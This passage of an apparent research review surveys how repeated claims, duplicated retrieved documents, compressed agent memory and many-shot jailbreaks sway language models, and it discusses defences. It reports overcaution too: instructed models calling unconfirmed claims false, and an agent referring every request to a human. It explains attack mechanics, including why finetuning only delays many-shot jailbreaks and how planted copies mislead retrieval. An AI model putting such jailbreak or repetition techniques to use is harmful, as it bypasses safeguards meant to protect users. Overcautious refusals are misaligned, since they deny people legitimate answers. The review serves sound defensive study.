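The measure is a gap, the score of the asserted answer minus the score of the model's original answer. If the original answer is true and the asserted one false, the gap is the log-likelihood difference with its sign reversed, and a positive gap means the model now prefers the false answer. The gap also converges, and the sign of its limit determines which answer the model would prefer after unlimited repetition.

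### What happened at 1,000 copies

Hu and colleagues tested six models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Mistral, Qwen and Apollo series. Their main questions included 1,769 from OpenBookQA, 370 from Mintaka and 191 from SimpleQA. At 1,000 copies of the assertion, 87% to 100% of each model's layers had settled by a loose criterion. With a tolerance ten times stricter, the share ranged from 34% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to 95%. The models' answer probabilities also levelled off.

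The researchers then estimated the limiting gap for each question and used its sign to predict whether repetition would change the answer. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions for each of three kinds of change, averaged across the six models.

| Change that the repeated sentence argues for | 500 copies | 750 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a right answer to a wrong one | 82.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
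| From a wrong answer to the right one | 80.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| From one wrong answer to another | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.1% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the method requires running the model on the long prompt first. It takes the representations that enter each layer and estimates from them what the attention heads would produce in the limit. By then the model has already computed its answer, so the method doesn't predict the effect of 1,000 copies from the effect of a few, or give a developer an early warning. The agreement does show that the mathematical description fits the models reasonably well.

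Most of the correct predictions were for answers that did change. Hu and colleagues report both accuracy and an F1 score. If a changed answer counts as the positive case, F1 leaves out correct predictions that an answer will stay the same, so the share of these predictions can be calculated from the two scores. For changes from right to wrong at 1,000 copies, it was only about 1% to 6% of all cases in five of the six models. Predicting a change every time would therefore have been at most about six percentage points less accurate for those models, and might have been more accurate.

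The same calculation implies that more than three quarters of the right answers scored for those five models became wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the exception, and at least half of its right answers stayed right. Some right answers therefore withstand 1,000 copies, but they appear to be a minority in most of these models.

### What a limit leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the effect of repetition has a limit, but that limit may well favour the false answer. In the toy case, the head ends up almost entirely on the false side. An attack succeeds once the effect is large enough to change the answer, even if it then stops growing.

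The existence of a limit also doesn't show that a model can tell repetition from evidence. The proof assumes that activations stay within a fixed bound, so the gap between two answers must be bounded too, even for a prompt containing a thousand independent reports. The theorem adds that with identical copies the gap settles on one value instead of varying within the bound. To show that models treat copies differently from evidence, an experiment would have to compare N copies with N independent reports. Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't provide that comparison. It uses distinct examples of a behaviour, whose effect follows a power law over hundreds of examples, but these aren't reports about a fact.

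The claim that some answers would survive unlimited repetition has another problem. Hu and colleagues describe the limit as depending on the question, but their proof, followed through all the layers, implies that it depends only on the repeated sentence and the last token of the prompt. The question has a fixed number of tokens, each with a limited weight, so its share of attention shrinks to zero as the copies multiply. The attention that tokens in the late copies give to the question shrinks in the same way, so later layers cannot recover the question from those tokens. Different questions can still have different limits, but only because the sentences repeated after them differ.

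A model near that limit would have almost no information left about the question, so it could not be keeping its answer by weighing the question against the assertion. Answers that survive 1,000 copies are more likely to come from models in which the question still has a lot of influence. This is plausible because attention weights are exponentials and can differ enormously. If the question's weight in the toy case were 100,000, 1,000 copies would have only about 1% of the total. The head's output would barely have moved and would look settled, but it would cross to the false side after 100,000 copies. The experiments are therefore good evidence about prompts of a practical length, but weaker evidence about unlimited repetition.

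These results also come from a rather artificial task. The assertion comes immediately before the cue for an answer, and several of the models are base models, trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, so they may simply be continuing the pattern.

### The first copy and the last

The theorem gives no estimate of how much the first few copies matter, which is the more practical question because few real prompts contain 1,000 copies of anything. Hu and colleagues also tested their six models on subsets of Farm and three other datasets, comparing the share of questions on which each model was misled after one repetition and after five. In 20 of the 24 comparisons, the share after five was at most 1.24 times the share after one, and for one model it fell on two datasets. The other four comparisons involved the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Falcon3-3B, on two datasets.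 The share rose from zero in one of these and more than doubled in the other three.

Together with the trivia results, a ratio close to one suggests that most of the effect usually comes from the first copy or two, much as the first exposure has the largest effect on people's truth ratings. The ratio does not measure how often the first copy misled a model.

Because the effect of repetition levels off, removing one of 100 copies does little to undo the damage. In the toy case, it would change the head's output by less than 0.002. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports something similar among agents that schedule meetings through shared message boards. Hostile agents had falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which other agents had accepted this claim, deleted some of the messages,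 and asked those agents again.

| Messages deleted | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary one | 50% |
| A random selection, equal in number to the redundant set | 41% |
| The redundant set that supported the false answer | 2% |

Deleting the redundant set also raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 80%. Removing a false claim from a prompt therefore requires finding every copy, including those that seem redundant. The result is less informative about whether the agents had been too trusting, since a colleague's message is usually good evidence about who is travelling.

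### Repeating a claim or arguing for it

Xu and colleagues used Farm to compare plain repetition with logical arguments, claims of expertise and emotional appeals. Unlike repetition, the other three strategies used a different message for each turn. Across every combination of five models and four question sets, logical arguments misled the model most often in 15 of the 20 cases and claims of expertise did in the other five, so repetition was never the most effective strategy.

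Each argument ended by restating the false claim, so the models saw the claim as often as they did under plain repetition. The extra effect must have come from the added material, though its length may have contributed as well as its content. The arguments were fabricated. In the whale example, the user claimed that a discovery in marine palaeontology showed that no whale of Jonah's time could have swallowed a man. A model that cannot check such a claim has some reason to take it more seriously than a bare assertion, but the models had just answered these questions correctly. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, a later paper by Tan, Chin and colleagues, found that GPT-4o was also vulnerable to sustained persuasion. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, was only 27.32% when a user kept arguing for wrong answers.

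Longer discussions can move a model's opinions too. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two positions on moral dilemmas and on safety questions, such as whether an assistant should comply with a concerning request. The models chose again after ten rounds of debating another model or listening to one that tried to persuade them. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% after persuasion that relied on information. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%.

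Geng and colleagues did not test what happened when the other model repeated the same argument ten times, so their results do not show how much of the change came from new arguments. Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is not an error in the way that accepting a false claim is. In the debates, the model itself also wrote arguments for its assigned side, and those stayed in the prompt when it answered the second time.

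Most of the shift in the models' stated positions came in the early rounds, although the later rounds brought new text. The effect can therefore level off even when the text is not repeated, so a plateau does not prove that a model has detected repetition. But when Geng and colleagues had the models choose tools or actions that implied one position or the other, the choices kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

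The shifts also did not always depend on statements about the issue in question. In another experiment, models read long political texts before answering survey questions. After reading a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases, and it still did so when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question.

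## Repeated documents against a more credible source

So far, the repeated claim has mostly competed with something the model had learned in training. Many chatbots instead answer from documents, often about matters their training never covered. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages related to the user's question, software adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Developers use it to keep answers current and reduce invented facts, but the passages can disagree, and the model then has to resolve the conflict.

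A search that finds one relevant passage tends to find its copies too, so the same claim often appears several times in the results. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for near-identical text in 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many copies. Of 150 linked pairs they classified, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were shared between titles with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated. An attacker can create the same pattern by publishing one claim on many websites.

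### Two tables that disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied what happens when the repeated claim comes from a less credible source than its rival. They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, buildings, companies and other things. In one example, two tables describing a woman named Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, and the model must pick the correct date by answering A or B. Because Sarah Kim does not exist, the model cannot rely on what it learned in training.

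The sources were invented too. One table might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. Real newspapers would have brought in whatever the models had learned about each paper's politics and reputation.

The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the answer:

source preference = p(answer A, sources named) − p(answer A, no sources named)

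A model might give the first date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when the registry supports it and a social media user supports the other date. Its preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference the model has for the date itself. Many models also favour a table for being first or second, so Schuster and colleagues presented every conflict in both orders.

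All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. When both tables had sources, the overall ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people and social media users). Eleven of the models ranked both institutions above both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers also had more influence. The circulation effect disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to big numbers.

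### Copies count for more than sources

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media users and varied how the users' side appeared. The models preferred the government most as a source and social media users least. The results table shows how far each version moved that preference, compared with a prompt that had one table from each source.

| Users' side of the conflict | Different users | Copies of their table | Average shift (points) |
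|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

With two tables from two users, every model switched from the government's answer to the users' answer. Taken alone, this could be a reasonable response to a majority. Suppose the two dates start out equally likely, the registry's statement multiplies the odds of its date by nine, and each user's statement independently multiplies the odds of the other date by two. The registry's date would then have a 69% probability. If each user's statement multiplied the odds by four instead, the users' date would be more likely. The right factors depend on how much to trust a registry over two strangers, which is a matter of judgement.

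The other two conditions show that the models were not weighing sources in this way. A single table with both names in its heading contains the same information as two tables with one name each, yet it had less than a fifth of the effect, and the models generally stayed with the government. One user's table shown twice adds no information at all, and it moved the models almost as far as two users did. Printing the two users' table a second time added about 28 points, while replacing the repeated user with a second user added only about 4. (These differences are approximate, because the averages ignore the direction of each model's shift.)

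A name in a heading is easy to overlook, which might explain why a second user in the same table had so little influence, but it would not explain the 30-point effect of an exact repeat. Repeating a table with no source was enough to overturn the models' preference for attributed information. Source labels still had some effect, since repetition had even more influence when neither side had a source.

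When asked directly, the models could also identify the more credible source. Schuster and colleagues asked about 15 kinds of contrast between sources, without showing any conflicting tables. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and contrast, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour and was significantly stronger. A model that rates the registry as more credible may therefore still give the answer from a social media user's table when that table appears twice.

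### People forget the source, but the model can still read it

Schuster and colleagues compare this result with a 1992 paper by Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci, who separated two influences on people's belief in a statement: memory of its source and familiarity with the statement. Participants learned statements from sources they had been told were truthful or untruthful. People who remember that a source was untruthful can discount its statement. But familiarity raises belief whether or not the source was truthful, so even a statement from an untruthful source can later seem truer than a new one.

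Forgetting the source can't explain the models' behavior, because the user's name appears above both copies in the prompt. It may not fully explain people's behavior either. In one experiment on repeated headlines, Pillai and Fazio asked participants how many different people had shared each headline. The average guess was 1.92 for headlines from one person and 2.11 for headlines from three. The third of participants who best distinguished the two kinds still believed them about equally (3.88 and 3.90 on a six-point scale).

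Repetition can sway people even within one short text. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) had 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group on preserving open land. Students who read one favourable comment rated the group's support at 4.66 out of 7. The rating was 5.43 when one person made three such comments and 6.22 when three people made one each. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly recalled how many people had spoken.

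One speaker repeating an opinion had about half the effect of three speakers on people, whereas one user repeating a claim had almost nine tenths of the effect of two users on the models. The comparison is loose because Weaver and colleagues measured how popular an opinion seemed, not whether a fact seemed true. In their next experiment, with 60 students, the repetitive speaker had slightly more effect than three people.

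People are better at distinguishing one repeated source from several different ones when the repetition goes on for longer. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts that cited experts in favour of genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, confidence rose by a similar amount whether the posts cited one expert or several. After that, it kept rising only for people who saw new experts. A second experiment with posts against the crops had a similar result. Schuster and colleagues added only one extra copy, so their experiment can't show whether models would also begin to distinguish the two cases in a longer series.

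### Does the result depend on the test?

The experiment with tables is clean but unusual. The models had to choose between two equally plausible answers without first reasoning in writing, and the documents had no style or argument to assess. In a separate test without repetition, Schuster and colleagues let the models answer "Can't be answered". Most models still chose one of the two answers most of the time, but that does not show what they would do with repeated tables.

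The news experiment by Metales and colleagues is useful here because it used short reports and had no rival claim. They showed four models reports from invented outlets, then asked whether claims about invented people were true. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
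| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they had little evidence besides the reports. Three copies from three outlets greatly increased acceptance in the two smaller models. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash believed almost any claim after one report, so repetition could add little.

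Repetition still had an effect when the models could answer "Unsure", so forcing a yes-or-no answer does not explain these results. With that option, phi4 called 33% of the false claims true after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%.

The results for a single outlet differ from those of Schuster and colleagues. Llama 3.2 3B was tested in both experiments. It followed a social media user whose table appeared twice, but it did not accept any false claims after seeing three copies of a news report from one outlet. The difference may come from the task. A model that must choose between two dates needs a way to break the tie and can use the number of copies, while a model judging one claim can simply reject it. Repetition from an openly named single source may therefore matter most when documents conflict. When a model only has to accept or reject a claim,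 an attacker may also need different outlet names, which are easy to invent.

More copies did not always make the models accept more false claims. With ten copies from ten outlets, Llama accepted 44% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both lower than with three copies. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit, which counted as not accepting the claim.

Exact copies are also the easiest kind of repetition to recognise. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines medical claims supported by several publications from one clinical trial. Each publication may add something, but they all draw on the same patients. Models can recognise that publications share a trial, but they still gave them too much weight as separate evidence. The paper also cites the GroupQA test, in which paraphrases of the same information could persuade models more than distinct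 supporting documents.

### Telling the model to ignore repetition

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to disregard repetition. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards the more credible source. It reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than the effect of two users' tables, as it should. But only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, ranked the sources as it had without repetition.

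Stronger instructions can also make a model too sceptical. In the news experiment, Metales and colleagues added a note telling the models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. A model should then treat three reprints as one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims after one report, but after three reprints with the note, it accepted none and called 90% of them false, although one unconfirmed report is no reason to think a claim false. The yes-or-no format probably contributed, because the model answered "Unsure" for every claim with the note when it had that option. Gemini 2.5 Flash also overcorrected. It accepted 20% of the claims after ten copies with the note, compared with 93% after a single report.

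*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured this effect exactly with newer models. In the test, two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states how closely one source's reports depend on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three separate reports if their errors are independent, as one if they are copies, and as 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence.

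The researchers then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule in all 744 cases, and the average squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044. A perfect reasoner's error would rise by almost exactly the same amount if it followed the rule, so the two models' answers must have been nearly perfect before the instruction. The same instruction increased Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030 when reports erred independently and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies.

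Strong current models can therefore weigh reports correctly when the prompt states how the reports are related. Real documents seldom include that information, so the harder task is to work out which reports are copies. A blanket rule to ignore repetition would avoid that task, but it would also discard real confirmation from independent reports.

### Training a model to answer alike with and without the copy

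Schuster and colleagues also tried changing the model itself. They made a trainable version of Gemma-3-4B, called the student, and kept the original unchanged as the teacher. For each conflict, they wrote one prompt without repetition and one in which a table appeared again. Training then reduced this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without the copy, student without the copy) + 0.8 × D(teacher without the copy, student with the copy)

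Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of answer probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second term penalises the student when the extra copy moves its answer away from the one the teacher would give without that copy.

The training used 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and named people as sources. The researchers tested the student on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and added an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. In conflicts between a government table and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a drop of 79.2%. The preference for government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the student kept 72.5% of it. The method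 therefore carried over to kinds of source that were not in the training data, although these results reflect both the training and the added instruction.

The method preserved the preference less well in conflicts between government and social media. Repetition moved the student by 7.2 points instead of 33.2, but its preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The method also treats the teacher's preferences as correct, so a model that favors the wrong sources would learn to keep favoring them.

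Removing duplicate tables before they reached the prompt would have solved the problem in this experiment without any training. Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to find in real collections, and that deleting them without considering who published them could discard useful information about sources. They don't know whether their training would work on ordinary documents. It would be particularly useful to test whether the trained model still gives more weight to a claim when two separately written reports agree on it.

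### When the source disappears

All these remedies depend on the prompt still showing where each claim came from. AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, often lose that information. Many use memory software that condenses past conversations into short facts and retrieves them later. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that condensing can make hearsay look like settled fact. When someone remarked that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, the memory product mem0 stored "Alice's clearance is admin". Mem0 and another product, LangMem, did this with all five phrasings of the remark that Kwon tried, while a simple store that kept the original sentences never did.

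Kwon then had five models decide whether to grant access requests from Alice, who was entitled only to view things. When the memory stated as fact that she was an administrator, each of the five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests, the highest rate possible with that mix of requests. When it said she was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models wrongly granted none, and the others wrongly granted 24% to 40%. "Reportedly" gave almost no protection, and four of the five models treated it exactly like a statement of fact.

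Kwon concludes that the agents respond to confident wording rather than to the source. Saying that the claim came from a user barely reduced the rate of wrong decisions, except in Claude Haiku 4.5, where it fell to 47%. Falsely attributing the claim to the "system of record" made no difference, but the rate was already at its ceiling and couldn't rise, so the test doesn't contradict the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing confirms that the evidence came from that source.

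The problem can arise without an attacker. In some of Kwon's test conversations, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost that status in a conversation the memory never recorded. The agent then granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. In another test, telling the memory software to preserve expressions of doubt cut wrong decisions based on hearsay from 45% to 10%. Telling the agent to distrust its memory also stopped the wrong decisions, but only because it then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct.

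Kwon tested single claims, but losing the source would also make repetition harder to discount. If three conversations mention the same rumour, the memory could store three unqualified statements with no sign that they share an origin. In Kwon's test, adding a staff directory to the prompt restored good decisions. The three models tested made no wrong decisions when they could check the directory, because its entry did not come from the remark that had made the memory misleading.

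## Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking repeats a behaviour, rather than a claim, in the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests. Here the attacker invents a long dialogue in which a chatbot complies with such requests, and ends it with the request they want answered. Each question-and-answer pair is called a shot.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reported that the attack fails with a few shots but succeeds with hundreds. When the final request was for violent, deceptive or other prohibited content, five shots had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, while 256 shots worked consistently. The researchers also gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, yes-or-no questions that test for malign personality traits such as psychopathy. After about 128 examples of malign answers, all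 five gave such answers.

The attack became practical because context windows grew. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that the typical window was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and that some models had windows of 1,000,000 tokens or more by April 2024. Anthropic told other developers about the weakness before publishing and had already added some protections to its own systems.

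The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's useful ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations can translate the next word, and this kind of learning improves with more examples. Anil and colleagues found that performance on harmless tasks, such as logic puzzles and trivia, improved along the same kind of curve as the jailbreak. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples, so they needed fewer to start complying. If the same mechanism produces both effects, a developer can't remove it without making the model worse at learning from the examples users provide.

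### Why finetuning only delayed the attack

The curve is a power law:

expected negative log-probability of the response = C × n⁻ᵃ + K

Here n is the number of shots. The negative log-probability is zero when the model is certain to give the harmful response, and it rises as the response becomes less likely. C sets how unlikely the response is after a single shot, a sets how quickly further shots make it more likely, and K is a lower limit on the negative log-probability, however many shots are used.

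The table shows the formula worked out for a one-word response, with made-up values and K = 0. The "typical" probabilities are geometric means over many questions, because the law averages logarithms.

| Shots | C = 4, a = 0.5 | C = 8, a = 0.5 | C = 4, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
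| 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Doubling C cuts the one-shot probability from 2% to 0.03%, but an attacker can still reach any given probability by using four times as many shots, so a one-shot test overstates the improvement. Lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 instead makes no difference at one shot, but the attacker would then need about a billion shots, rather than 64, to reach a probability of 0.61. A floor of K = 1 would also work, since it would keep the typical probability below 0.37 however long the prompt.

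Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C and left a unchanged. This held for both supervised finetuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its own answers. They then trained models on attacks of up to ten shots paired with harmless responses, and again only C rose. This is why Anthropic wrote that finetuning "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

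Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a delay can be enough to prevent the attack if the required prompt no longer fits in the context window. But context windows keep growing, and with a = 0.5, growth from 4,000 to 1,000,000 tokens would cancel out a nearly sixteenfold increase in C.

### A change in behaviour or in belief?

The examples in a many-shot jailbreak are all different, unlike the identical copies whose influence levels off, but the assistant behaves the same way in each. This is not the illusory truth effect, because the prompt repeats no statement that could come to seem truer. The researchers measured the probability of the harmful response and did not ask the model to judge whether anything was true. In one test, the examples showed an assistant insulting users who had asked ordinary questions, and the model learned to do the same. A model can learn to insult users without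 a change in its beliefs. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions relies on the model's factual knowledge staying the same, because the instructions would otherwise be useless.

The distinction is harder to draw when the examples contain wrong answers. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task with the labels consistently swapped, so that a positive review might be labelled "negative". They then read off the model's leading answer at each layer. In GPT-J, an older model, average accuracy over 14 tasks was 37.4% at the final layer, but 47.7% when the researchers switched off all layers after the 16th. They traced much of the loss in accuracy to a few attention heads in the late layers that copied the wrong labels from the earlier examples. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between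 prompts with wrong labels and prompts with correct ones.

These results suggest that the model still had some information favouring the right answer but overrode it. They don't show that it kept all of that information, because GPT-J scored 65.5% with correct labels and stopping early recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. Following the swapped labels is also a reasonable response to a prompt that seems to redefine them.

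In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation can change what looks like a model's internal record of truth. They trained a simple classifier to separate true answers from false ones using the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the classifier would not just detect which answer the model was about to give. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. The classifier's labels reversed on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed roughly the same on basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

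Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role set up by the conversation. Two of their other results fit this. The change was much weaker when the text was clearly framed as a science-fiction story, and the classifier's output switched back and forth during a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious. This switching is more like tracking what each speaker would say than being persuaded. The classifier may therefore be detecting what is true according to the current character, which would make it a poor test of whether a many-shot prompt changes the model's beliefs. A better test would end such a prompt with unrelated factual questions and questions about the subject of the harmful requests, then compare the answers with those the model gives without the prompt.

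### Inferring which assistant is speaking

The same idea of a role offers one explanation of the attack. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that initial training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports this with measurements. In several models, the main direction of variation among characters tracks how strongly a model is in its default Assistant role, and pushing its activations towards the Assistant end strengthens its harmless behaviour. If this is right, a dialogue in which the assistant keeps complying with harmful requests is evidence that the assistant in this text is a different character, one that doesn't refuse.

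By Bayes' rule, each example should then add a fixed amount to the logarithm of the compliant character's odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a version in which later examples count for less:

log odds of the character = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is the discount. If b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the compliant character is 5% after 9 examples, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81. The model seems safe for a while and then changes quite suddenly. If safety training lowered b to −12, cutting the starting odds by a factor of about 400, reaching 50% would take 144 examples instead of 36. Safety training would again delay the jailbreak, for much the same reason as in the power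 law.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples from questionnaires for five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. The formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual answer probabilities. Adding a persona's direction to the model's activations shifted the curve as if b had changed. The tipping points predicted from the examples and the added direction together had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. "Belief" in this work means belief about which character is answering, so the results don't show whether the model comes to believe a false fact.

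Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues used a similar approach in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) to study what safety training changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In small models trained from scratch on artificial data, light finetuning mostly changed these starting probabilities, while heavier finetuning also damaged the models' knowledge of the unwanted task. Larger models needed more finetuning before this happened. Many-shot jailbreaking may therefore work partly because safety training is small in scale compared with the training before it.

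A good fit doesn't prove that models carry out Bayesian inference. In tests on seven real models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a simple power law, neither of which assumes inference. Arora and colleagues say only that the Bayesian account is compatible with how the models behave. Bayes' rule also doesn't include the discount α, which Bigelow added because earlier measurements had shown that later examples have less effect.

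### Drift that resembles finetuning

Another explanation compares the examples to training data. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for one harmful question preceded by different numbers of examples. After one example, the activations lay among those for harmful questions, which the models refuse. After 16, they lay among those for harmless questions, and the activations after 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between the two. They interpret this drift as a temporary form of finetuning, in which reading the examples has about the same effect on the activations as brief training on them.

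The measured drift is good evidence that the examples act cumulatively. The accompanying mathematics is less convincing. Chen and colleagues say they prove that reading the examples is equivalent to finetuning, but their main derivation assumes that the prompt acts like one small training step and then works out what that step would do. The step is also an average over the N examples, so if they all push in about the same direction, it is no larger for 100 examples than for 10. The formula therefore doesn't explain why longer attacks are stronger.

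The two explanations may be compatible, because a model could infer which character is speaking through computations that resemble training steps. But they suggest looking for different changes inside the model. If the persona explanation is right, a many-shot prompt should move the model away from the Assistant end of the axis even when the final question is harmless. Chen and colleagues measured a drift in how the model classifies one harmful question, and a model could start treating that question as harmless without otherwise changing character.

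### Defences in the prompt

Anil and colleagues' most effective defence in the original research was a written warning against being jailbroken, placed before and after the user's text. On requests involving deception, with 205 shots, it reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warning made the model less useful for ordinary requests.

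The position of protective text seems to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues added one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's final question. The table shows how often the many-shot attack succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as scored by an automated judge.

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals added to the prompt | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
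| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The same single refusal protected Llama only a little at the start of the prompt (58.0%) and somewhat more in the middle (42.5%). Simple versions of both explanations don't easily explain this difference, because if each example contributes evidence or a small training step, and the contributions just add up, their order should not matter. Chen and colleagues say that the refusal pulls the model's representation of the harmful question back to where it was. However, models of this kind process text from left to right, so text after the question can't change how the model has already represented the question. The refusal must act later, when the model begins its reply, perhaps because the model gives extra weight to the most recent example.

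The defence had few side effects. It added about 0.05 seconds to the response time, and Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. Llama's refusal rate on one test of harmless questions that sound harmful rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Some of the attack figures need checking because Chen and colleagues label the table's results as coming from 32 shots, but elsewhere they give Qwen's rate without the defence as 22.0% at 32 shots, rising to 39.5% with longer prompts.

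Instructions at the start of a prompt may also become less effective as the prompt gets longer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested this with four other kinds of jailbreak, adding varying amounts of filler text. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the opening text that a developer writes, worked well in short prompts, but in long ones the models did worse than with no instructions. Defences that adjusted the model's activations at every token kept working. These defences require access to the model's internals, whereas anyone who controls the prompt can add a warning or a refusal.

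### Training and reasoning as defences

Finetuning can do more than delay the attack, at least in a small model. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. They combined this with input sanitization, which strips the user's text of the special markers that separate speakers' turns, so that an invented dialogue looks less like a real one.

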